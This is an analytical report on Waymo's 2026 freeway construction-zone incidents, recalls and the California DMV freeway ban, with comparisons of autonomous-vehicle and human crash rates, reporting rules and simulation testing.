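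On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Knowing the roadworks schedule would help with the kind of error made in Phoenix, but it would help less in the Bay Area cases, where cones already marked the closure.

The 13 entries happened on only three dates, probably because the cars ran the same or very similar software. If one car misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too, whereas human drivers vary more. There were therefore fewer than 13 separate failures, but a single misread closure can send one car after another towards the same road crew.

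Elliot Slade was riding in one of the Bay Area cars with his fiancée. He told CBS News that the car sped up with construction signs, lights and police in the distance. He said the lanes had been merging just before the car entered the construction zone, according to The Washington Times (2026). In a post quoted by SFist (2026), he wrote that it "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops". The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

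Slade was frightened and had no instruments, so his account is weak evidence of the car's exact speed. But it is consistent with Waymo's statement that its cars could "enter and drive at speed" in these zones. SFist also reported that a second video showed a remote operator taking over before the incident. Waymo says its remote assistants advise the software and do not drive, so the video may show an assistant answering a question.

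Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and the company soon announced that it had paused freeway service in all four of its freeway markets. On 8 June, its safety board decided to recall all 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. It reported no collisions or injuries from the entries into construction zones, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

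### How a planner can choose the closed lane

Waymo attributed the defect to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second explanation involves ranking because, as Jacobs points out in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, the software constantly has to decide whether to respond first to vehicles, debris or lane markings.

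A simple calculation shows how either fault can send a car through the cones. Imagine a car approaching a point where traffic squeezes into one lane beside a closed one. It can merge into the open lane, enter the closed lane or stop before the cones. The planner gives each option a cost and picks the lowest:

$$\text{cost} = r \times H + p \times K$$

Here *r* is the estimated chance of a collision and *H* is the harm a collision would do. In the second part, which applies only to the closed lane, *p* is the software's estimated probability that the lane is closed, and *K* is the penalty for driving in a closed lane.

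Let *H* be 1,000. The merge is tight, so the software puts the chance of a collision there at 1 percent, a cost of 10. Stopping in front of fast traffic carries a 2 percent chance, a cost of 20. The closed lane looks empty and gets only 0.1 percent, a cost of 1 before the penalty. (All of these values are made up, and Waymo's real planner is certainly more complicated.)

| What the software makes of the closure | Merge | Enter the closed lane | Stop | Choice |
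|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises it (*p* = 0.95) and gives it a high penalty (*K* = 50) | 10 | 48.5 | 20 | Merge |
| Barely recognises it (*p* = 0.1), with the same high penalty | 10 | 6 | 20 | Closed lane |
| Recognises it (*p* = 0.95) but gives it a low penalty (*K* = 5) | 10 | 5.75 | 20 | Closed lane |

The car enters the lane whenever *p* × *K* is less than 9, where *p* is the car's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed and *K* is the penalty for entering a closed lane. With a penalty of 50, the car stays out if *p* is at least 18 percent, but with a penalty of 5, it enters even if *p* is 100 percent.

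The planner chooses the closed lane partly because it looks empty, but workers may be standing behind a parked truck, a digger may swing round, or the road surface may be missing. A planner that counts only the objects it detects will underestimate the danger, so the penalty for using the lane has to account for hazards it can't detect. Once the car has passed the cones, returning means crossing them again into faster traffic while the lane ahead still looks clear, so repeating the calculation could keep the car in the zone.

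Waymo's June remedy made its cars better at recognizing construction zones, which raises *p*, and gave those zones more priority over other hazards, which raises *K*. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might already be in a zone, which limits the damage when the other two changes fail.

### Why the same error is worse at freeway speed

A car covers 100 metres in 3.4 seconds at 65 mph and in almost 9 seconds at 25 mph. At the higher speed it also carries nearly seven times as much kinetic energy. Road crews work facing away from traffic because the cones are supposed to keep it out. A worker next to a running engine might notice the slower car in time to step aside, but he has little chance of avoiding the faster one.

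Stopping for a row of cones whose meaning is unclear is usually harmless on a city street. It is more dangerous on a freeway, because a driver 100 metres behind at 65 mph would reach the stopped car in 3.4 seconds, or in 5.6 seconds if the car had only slowed to 25 mph. Many cones are on the shoulder and pose no danger, so a car that braked hard whenever their meaning was unclear would create a new hazard several times a night. Waymo's flooding recall also involved faster roads, where its cars slowed for deep water but didn't stop.

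Once the car is inside the closure, slowing right down becomes much safer than driving on, because ordinary traffic is on the other side of the cones. Some risk remains, since construction trucks use the lane and other Waymo cars may be following. The right response to the cones therefore depends on which side of them the car is on, and a car that hasn't recognised the closure cannot determine that.

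### The return to freeways and the November incidents

Waymo began installing the remedy on 16 June, started to resume freeway operations on 25 June and finished updating the cars on 29 June, according to its amended filing with NHTSA. News reports put the return later, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates it to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Both accounts may be right if Waymo first ran the cars without paying passengers.

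Wilkins, who quotes Waymo's next recall filing, reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. The entries involved both the fifth- and sixth-generation systems. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". This wording suggests that the update kept cars away from closures more than it improved their ability to recognise them, though the phrase is too short to be sure. Wilkins reports that three cars drove into lanes coned off for construction a few days later.

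California's DMV also described three Waymo cars entering an active construction closure, on US 101 near Burlingame. But its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, dated that incident to 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. If he and the filing mean the same three cars, one of the dates is wrong. An entry on 5 November would have come before the latest update, but one a few days later would mean the update had not prevented it. Either way, the June remedy had not solved the problem.

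On 6 November, another Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break that the California Highway Patrol was running on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris from the road. In a traffic break, patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. A widely shared video shows the Waymo speeding past stopped traffic and trying to go round the patrol cars, at one point with its turn signal on. According to the patrol, Freedom Bunker reports, several officers had to block the car with their cruisers before it stayed back, and the patrol had no communication with Waymo about it.

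This is harder to excuse than misreading a row of cones, because slowing down was not dangerous when everyone else on the road had already slowed or stopped. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake, but Waymo has not confirmed that. The June update improved the software's response to emergency vehicles, but only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". A traffic break for debris isn't a construction zone, so that improvement may never have taken effect.

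### The order and the rules behind it

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway, whether for testing or with passengers. The order became public on 17 November. Groveman said the department had found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones with construction workers, vehicles and equipment. The DMV added that this had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

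Waymo then went further than California had asked and suspended freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas. News reports counted the suspension as the second halt of the year. Waymo's filing also shows an earlier restriction after the Phoenix incidents in April, so the company had now limited freeway driving three times in about seven months.

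Taxis confined to surface streets take different routes, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) noted that this could change the length and cost of trips compared with Uber or Lyft. The order doesn't stop Waymo from driving on California freeways with a person at the wheel, and the company told CBS News it would continue such testing.

The DMV could single out freeways because of rules it had adopted on 28 April 2026, which, according to Freedom Bunker, let it place targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet for public safety. In 2023, it had suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. A regulator whose main tool is a complete shutdown has a reason to wait for an injury, so one that can close a single type of road can act sooner. The DMV acted five days after the traffic break.

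A narrow restriction also has a weakness, since the software that misreads cones on a freeway also drives on city streets. The DMV's order makes sense only if the same mistake does much less harm there or happens less often. It very likely does much less harm, because city speeds are lower, as discussed above. It's plausible that it also happens less often, but the order doesn't depend on that.

Some of the new rules implement Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed to close a gap in traffic enforcement. *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that in September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because it had no driver. The bill would originally have allowed tickets, but late amendments replaced them with a report of "noncompliance" that police send to the DMV. Peter Finn of the Teamsters union compared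 the report to a "courtesy note". Arizona and Texas already let officers cite a driverless car's registered owner.

California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes what the DMV eventually adopted:

- Police may cite the company that owns the car for its traffic violations.
- Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds.
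- Emergency officials can send an electronic request for a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Cars that violate it may cost the company its permit or bring new restrictions.

These powers would help more at a fire or a parade, where the area does not move, than in a traffic break. At 65 mph a car travels more than two miles in two minutes, so one already approaching on Interstate 280 could have reached the patrol cars before the request took effect. On a freeway the software therefore has to recognise the patrol cars by itself.

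### "Imminent hazard" and 10,000 zones a day

In response to the order, Waymo said the encounters on US 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions". It later said the same of the closed-lane events that led to its November recall. In May it had said its cars safely navigate construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day".

The absence of injuries is good news but weak evidence about the risk. Waymo's two recall filings describe 24 entries into closed ramps or lanes, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. Even if one entry in nine led to a collision, an appalling rate, there would be about a 6 percent chance of no collisions in 24 independent entries. These entries came in clusters, with several cars passing the same crew on the same night, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent trials would.

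The figure of 10,000 a day is more informative, but it covers construction zones in general, including those on surface streets, where a car can stop if its system is uncertain. At that rate, the fleet would have passed some 380,000 zones between 11 April and 18 May, or about 29,000 for each of the 13 entries. If only one zone in 100 was a freeway closure (a guess, since Waymo did not publish the split), the cars met about 3,800 closures and entered roughly one in 290, which is 100 times the rate for all zones. Waymo has the data to calculate the actual rate, and publishing it would strengthen the company's case if the results are good.

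Waymo's surface-street service already suggests that its cars usually handle traffic cones well. The claim supports this, but it doesn't show that the cars are safe around freeway roadworks.

The DMV's finding has limits too. A hazard doesn't require an injury, and the department had good reason for concern because the same kind of error had recurred after a recall, in places where people were working on foot. But it didn't compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, who also drive into work zones, sometimes drunk or asleep, and there is little freeway crash data to check either side's claim against. The order is best read as a judgement that Waymo's fix had failed and that the next failure could kill someone. On the evidence of October and November, that judgement seems right to me even without a comparison, because a company that has recalled its cars for entering closed lanes should confirm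 that the repair works before the cars drive near road crews.

### What Waymo must prove to return

The order has no end date. Waymo has to show the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions". According to CBS News, this requires evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The department will review the corrections before deciding whether to lift the order. It has not announced a pass mark, such as a number of closures the cars must handle without a mistake.

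A few weeks without a new entry into a freeway closure would not be enough to show that a fix works. After the June remedy, the first new entry that Wilkins reports came on 1 October, at least two months after the cars returned to freeways, and at least seven more followed within about five weeks. To be 95 percent confident that its cars enter fewer than one freeway closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an error. It can get some of these from tests with a specialist at the wheel, who can take over before the car reaches the workers, and still count the error. It can get more from simulation and closed tracks, if the staged closures are as untidy as real ones.

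Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One was for closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other was for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had already completed the update for this second recall on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of recalled cars as 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

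Waymo said the two recalls cover closed freeway lanes and hand signals at intersections. That description doesn't include a line of patrol cars holding back freeway traffic, and the DMV has asked for evidence on emergency vehicles as well as construction zones.

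## What crash rates show about city streets and freeways

The incidents described so far show how self-driving cars fail, but not how often. Twelve citations for passing school buses mean little without the number of miles driven and the rate for human drivers on the same kind of road. Researchers can now make that comparison for Waymo's crashes on surface streets, where its cars have a far lower crash rate than human drivers. Waymo has published no equivalent figure for freeways, where it suspended service in November 2026.

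### What companies have to report

Most of these comparisons use crashes reported under a single federal order, NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. It requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June and runs for three years from the date of issue.

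| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

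According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the earlier rules had a one-day reporting deadline and no damage threshold for driverless cars. The new exemption mostly covers minor damage that someone else does to a driverless car. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the changes dropped some useful reporting and did little about companies that underreport. The changes matter less for comparisons of injuries and airbag deployments, which companies still have to report. Waymo (2025) explained in its release notes how it had handled the change.

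Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, the crash description, and whether the car was within its operational design domain. The last item would show whether the system was designed for the road where it crashed.

The biggest gap in the public data is mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The public can therefore calculate a rate from the reported crashes only if a company volunteers its mileage, as Waymo does.

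Raw crash counts are a poor substitute for crash rates. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives more than 2,400 reported crashes for cars with driver assistance between July 2021 and November 2023, and nearly 340 for automated driving systems. The first group includes a very large number of privately owned cars, and the reporting order covers only their more serious crashes. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) analysed records in which Tesla had reported the most crashes. That could be because its cars were driven more, were driven more dangerously or automatically sent more crash data to the company.

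### Waymo's figures and how it builds the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver or safety operator in the car. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark for the same cities and counts every crash in which one of its cars hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
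|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, all cities | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any injury, Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Any injury, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Any injury, Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Any injury, Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Any injury, Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| Serious injury or death, all cities | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The 95 percent figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo's rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 at the benchmark rate. Even if the true average were eight, three could occur by chance, but eight would still be about 85 percent below the benchmark.

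Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, while the human benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix. The size of the reduction in each city therefore depends mainly on the benchmark and how Waymo calculates it.

Waymo starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of the miles people drive. It keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, then calculates a rate for each small area of the city. It weights these areas by where its own cars drive and corrects for injury crashes that people never report to the police:

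$$\text{benchmark} = \frac{1}{1-u}\sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

Here *r* is the police-reported rate in area *i*, *w* is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, and *u* is the share of injury crashes that go unreported, which NHTSA estimates at 32 percent nationally. The weighting can change the result greatly. In an invented example, drivers have 5 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. People who do a fifth of their driving downtown average 2.6, but the right benchmark for a taxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown is 4.1.

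The benchmark also has to count vehicles rather than crashes. When two cars collide, the police record one crash, but both drivers were in it. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles if each collision counts once, and 3.3 if each vehicle counts. Comparing a company's rate with the lower number would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

Waymo doesn't state whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway driving. It describes its freeway miles as "limited" and plans to analyse them separately once there are enough. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts. At a difference of 3.10 crashes per million miles, that corresponds to about 271 million miles, so Waymo applied the surface-street benchmark to nearly all of the total. Either the total excludes freeway miles, or Waymo compared some freeway miles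 with a benchmark that is too high for them.

The error would be small. If a tenth of the miles had been on freeways, and people had one injury crash per million miles there, the reduction would be 81 percent instead of 82. Both figures are guesses, and the freeway share is probably too high.

### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its own comparison, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and aimed to count only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The researchers removed duplicate records and incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash took place, which left 736 crashes. They judged each one by its damage, injuries and type of impact, and classed 22 percent as likely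 to be reported to the police.

Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68 percent lower than the rate for human drivers in the same places and years. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, though IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage data.

IIHS found a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90 percent. Unlike Waymo, IIHS included crashes that damaged only property, and a car that other drivers often bump at low speed could have many of those but few injuries. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the busier parts of the city, which probably raises the benchmark and makes the reduction larger.

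In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. Waymo began limited service there only in 2024, so the sample was small. If there were four crashes, for example, the true average could be anywhere from about one to ten. Waymo's cars have since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, so the early result was probably due to chance or specific to minor crashes.

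The IIHS result also depends on a judgement about which crashes people would report. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar written standard to descriptions of a comparable set of crashes, and classed 26.8 percent as certainly or possibly reportable. If the number of Waymo's driverless crashes counted as reportable rose in the same proportion, the 68 percent reduction would fall to about 60 percent.

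### How far the objections reduce the difference

One criticism of Waymo's figures is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the researcher Noah Goodall that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the overall rate. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on current road safety. That comparison is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but it doesn't show that they drive as well as a careful person.

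Another objection is that many of the cars are empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Jang found that the car was empty in 52 percent of driverless crashes. Among crashes severe enough to compare with police records, someone was injured in 44 percent of those with an occupied automated car and 14 percent of those with an empty one. Waymo points out that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that crashes that deployed an airbag, which don't depend on passengers, also fell by 82 percent. The airbag figure is a good answer, but empty cars still account for part of the difference in injuries.

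The correction for unreported crashes may also be wrong for cities, because it is a national estimate. The table applies each objection to Waymo's injury rate.

| Change to the comparison | Waymo | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Police already record every injury crash | 0.67 | 2.56 | −74% |
| Every human driver is sober, rested, attentive and cautious | 0.67 | 2.51 | −73% |
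| Waymo's cars always carry someone | 1.04 | 3.77 | −72% |
| All three changes | 1.04 | 1.71 | −39% |

These are rough calculations. Goodall's ratio covers crashes in general, not injury crashes in Waymo's cities, and Jang's sample is small and includes other companies. Occupied cars also make different trips from empty ones. But Waymo still does better than human drivers even in the last row, which assumes that the police miss no crashes and people always drive well.

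The human benchmark does not adjust for time of day, which understates Waymo's reduction in crashes. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that human crash rates between midnight and 4 am are 2 to 6 times the average, depending on the city and the day. People drive 1.5 percent of their miles in those hours, and Waymo drives four times that share of its own. If the night rate is four times the average, a benchmark matched to Waymo's hours would be about 14 percent higher, and the 82 percent reduction would become 84 percent.

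The newer age and modern safety equipment of Waymo's cars explain very little of the gap. In the insurance data summarised in Jang's pricing study, mentioned earlier, Di Lillo and colleagues found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven cars, and 92 percent fewer than human-driven cars of all ages.

Adjusting for the type of street is harder. Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, according to TechSpot. Weighting by area does not fully correct for this difference, since a single neighbourhood contains both quiet streets and fast arterials. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also say that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmark covers the same areas, so the comparison is still fair there, but it doesn't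 show how the cars would perform on roads they haven't driven.

### The crashes that the cars avoid

The totals don't show the large differences between types of crash. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million rider-only miles. InsideEVs lists the results by crash type, and Waymo has since extended them to 271.3 million miles.

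| Type of injury crash | Reduction at 56.7 million miles | Reduction at 271.3 million miles | Crashes at 271.3 million miles (Waymo / benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 96% | 96% | 15 / 404 |
| Single vehicle | 93% | 97% | 2 / 72 |
| Pedestrian | 92% | 93% | 7 / 93 |
| Cyclist | 82% | 86% | 9 / 65 |
| Rear-end | 28% | 48% | 88 / 169 |

Most of the benefit comes from situations that are rare on freeways. Crashes at intersections and crashes with pedestrians and cyclists make up more than 60 percent of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. Rear-end crashes, which happen on any road, show by far the smallest reduction in the table. Waymo's advantage is greatest at junctions and around pedestrians, contrary to the common claim that self-driving cars can't handle these in cities.

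Other drivers usually cause the rear-end crashes involving Waymo's cars, so the low reduction in these crashes is not mainly a failure of its software. In the *Where ADS Crashes Differ* data, Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead in about 12 severe rear-end crashes for every 100 in which they were hit from behind. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every rear-end crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit. Software can do little about a driver behind who isn't looking, though a car that brakes abruptly would be hit more often. Jang found no sign of abrupt braking in how the driverless cars were moving when they were struck, but the data can't rule it out.

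Jang compares the share of driverless-car crashes that each crash type makes up with its share in a national sample of human crashes. This method doesn't require mileage, so it can include companies that publish none. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for people, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. These results are consistent with Waymo's, but they don't measure how often a fleet crashes, since a company's cars could have the same mix of crash types as human drivers and crash ten times as often.

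The same study exposed several traps in the federal data:

- Waymo records a driverless car's operator as "None", but Cruise entered "Remote". Anyone who selects only "None" gets almost nothing but Waymo crashes.
- Companies tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even after light damage. Only the automated car needed a tow in 791 crashes, and the other party did in 159, so towing is a bad measure of how severe these crashes were.
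- The companies write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model reading the descriptions reached that conclusion in only seven.

### What human drivers do on freeways

Human drivers have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on surface streets, despite the higher speeds. Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, report that the US road death rate in 2023 was 2.7 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. That figure counts country roads as surface streets, though they differ greatly from city streets. In the 50 most populous urban areas, Waymo puts the rate of fatal crashes at 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways.

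Crash rates can depend as much on the city as on the type of road. Drivers on Atlanta's freeways have 2.4 injury crashes per million miles, more than the 0.7 on Phoenix's freeways and even the 1.95 in Waymo's benchmark for Phoenix's streets.

People have fewer injury crashes per mile on Phoenix's freeways than on its surface streets, so their freeway rate is harder to beat. Waymo's cars have 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer than people have on the surface streets there. The same rate on the city's freeways would be only 20 percent lower than people's. Waymo's freeway rate might be much lower than its street rate, as it is for people, but the city street figures don't show whether it is.

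Combining freeway and surface-street crashes into one rate can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose an assistance feature has no effect on safety, so drivers have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 2.5 on surface streets whether or not they use it. If they do a third of their driving on freeways, their overall rate is 2.0. If they use the feature mainly on freeways, so that 90 percent of its miles are there, the rate with it on is 1.15. An advertisement could truthfully claim that the crash rate with the feature on is 42 percent below the drivers' overall rate, even though the feature prevents no crashes.

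### Tesla's figures

Tesla publishes separate crash figures for its driver assistance on highways and on other roads. The separation helps because each figure should be compared with human drivers on the same kind of road. A lower crash rate on highways doesn't by itself mean that the software handles highways better, because people also have fewer crashes on freeways.

Crash rates for automated and human driving are comparable only if they use the same definitions. "Highway" must cover the same roads in both, since some highways are not freeways, including the roads in Williston and Delray Beach where Autopilot users died. If a count includes only crashes with airbag deployments, the human benchmark must too. The cutoff for counting crashes after the software switches off also matters, because drivers often take over just before an impact. NHTSA's 30-second cutoff would capture those crashes,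 but a much shorter one would miss some.

Outsiders can't check Tesla's crash rates against the federal reports, which list crashes but not miles driven. They also can't correct for drivers who turn the system off in heavy rain or at awkward junctions, so that those harder miles count as manual driving. With a Level 2 system, any crash rate measures the driver and the software together. A low rate could mean that the software seldom errs or that drivers usually catch its errors, so it's weak evidence that the software would be safe without a driver.

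Even less data is available for estimating the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis. The fleet's mileage has to be estimated, and if the true mileage is twice the estimate, the true crash rate is half the calculated one. Comparing that rate with police-reported human crashes would add a larger error. IIHS judged that people would have reported only 22 percent of the automated-car crashes in its sample, so counting all of them makes a fleet look four or five times as dangerous. The ratio may be different for Tesla, whose service opened in the same month that the damage threshold took effect. Tesla has also withheld the descriptions that researchers would need to sort its crashes.

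On the other hand, the human observers in the first cars may have prevented crashes that the software alone would have had. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether Tesla's robotaxis crash more or less often than human drivers in Austin.

### How many miles without a death would be enough

Zero deaths is an encouraging record, but how much it proves depends on the distance. If a fleet's true death rate is λ per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of none in *n* miles is

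$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

To find the highest rate still compatible with that record at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death could still have a true rate as high as 3 deaths per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives the American rate on all roads in 2022 as about 1.34. The freeway rate has to be lower. If a third of all miles are on freeways (a rough assumption) and the death rate elsewhere is 2.7 times as high, the freeway rate is about 0.63.

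| Freeway miles with no deaths | Highest likely rate per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers on freeways |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 | 480 times as high |
| 10 million | 30 | 48 times as high |
| 100 million | 3 | 4.8 times as high |
| 480 million | 0.63 | Equal |

A company's cars would need to drive 480 million freeway miles without a death to show that they are probably no deadlier than human drivers on freeways. Waymo's total on all roads grew from about 220 million miles in March 2026 to 271 million in June. At that pace, if a tenth of the new miles were on freeways, reaching 480 million freeway miles would take about 24 years. A single death would increase the time needed, even if another driver caused the crash.

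The formula also assumes a constant rate, but software updates can change the rate, and identical cars can make the same mistakes. A clean record is therefore less informative than the table suggests.

Waymo could publish a useful freeway injury rate long before it had driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. Human drivers have 0.7 injury crashes per million miles on Phoenix's freeways, so about 4.3 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate there. In practice a fleet would have some injury crashes, often through no fault of its own, and would need a few times that distance. The injury rate would only partly stand in for the death rate. Scanlon and colleagues found that deadly crashes more often than ordinary ones involve a single vehicle, a head-on collision or a pedestrian, so a fleet could do well on common crashes and badly in the rare situations that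 kill, such as a car entering lanes where people are working.

### What controlled tests measure

Simulators and test tracks can produce rare events on demand. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this at the University of Michigan with Autoware, open-source driving software widely used by researchers. They ran two tests on it in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's closed course.

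The first resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For each skill, the researchers generated between 33 and 99 cases of low, medium and high risk, based partly on how real drivers behave, and ran every case three times. The software failed a skill if any run included a collision. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills.

| Situation | Share of cases ending in a collision | Result |
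|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 0% | Pass |
| Person crosses at a crosswalk | 0% | Pass |
| Person crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle enters the lane | 71% | Fail |
| Autoware turns left across oncoming traffic | 3% | Fail |

The two pedestrian results show why it helps to test the skills separately. Uber's software in Tempe also handled people differently away from crosswalks, and a test like this could have exposed that weakness without putting anyone in front of the car. But the pass mark is strict. Autoware failed the left turn with collisions in 3 percent of cases, many of them deliberately difficult. The "6 out of 14" result counts that failure the same as hitting most of the pedestrians.

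The second test estimates a crash rate. In ordinary simulated traffic the software might drive for a very long time before anything dangerous happened, so the researchers made other vehicles behave dangerously more often than they do in reality. They then gave the resulting crashes less weight. If the simulator makes a manoeuvre 1,000 times as common as on real roads, a crash that results from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. This gives the right average as long as the researchers know how common each manoeuvre really is.

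Autoware crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate of three per million miles. As a check, the team also ran simulated human drivers through the same streets, and their crash rate was within 3 percent of the rate for real drivers. The researchers also found, without looking for it, that Autoware stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts. Its developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

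Software that hits simulated pedestrians isn't ready for real ones, but software that avoids them may still fail in situations the simulator doesn't contain. Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not match commercial systems like Waymo's, so its failures are weak evidence about cars already on the road. They also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving in two situations on the physical track, one with another vehicle and one with a vulnerable road user, and it passed both. They meant this to show that the method works with a real car, and two situations are far too few to rate the software.

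The tests also covered only city driving, by day and in good weather, on roads with a 30 mph limit. The same approach could test how a car responds to lane closures at freeway speed, but it would need a different course. The simulated course includes an urban arterial 1,000 feet (305 metres) long, which a car at 70 mph would cover in less than ten seconds.

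## What the cases have in common and where they differ

There is too little freeway data to compare crash rates by road type, so the individual cases are the best evidence of why a system does well on one road and badly on another. In the table, "inside" means the maker intended the system for that kind of road.

| Case | Road | Level | Design domain | Step that failed | Who had to catch the error | Who acted afterwards |
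|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | City street, 45 mph | 4, in testing | Inside | Classification and prediction | Safety operator | Uber and Arizona's governor |
| Tesla, Williston (2016) and Delray Beach (2019) | Divided highways with cross traffic | 2 | Outside | Detection | Driver | Tesla, with earlier warnings |
| Tesla, Key Largo, 2019 | Road with a junction | 2 | Outside | Disputed | Driver | A jury |
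| Tesla Full Self-Driving at red lights | City streets | 2 | Inside | Not established | Driver | NHTSA, still investigating |
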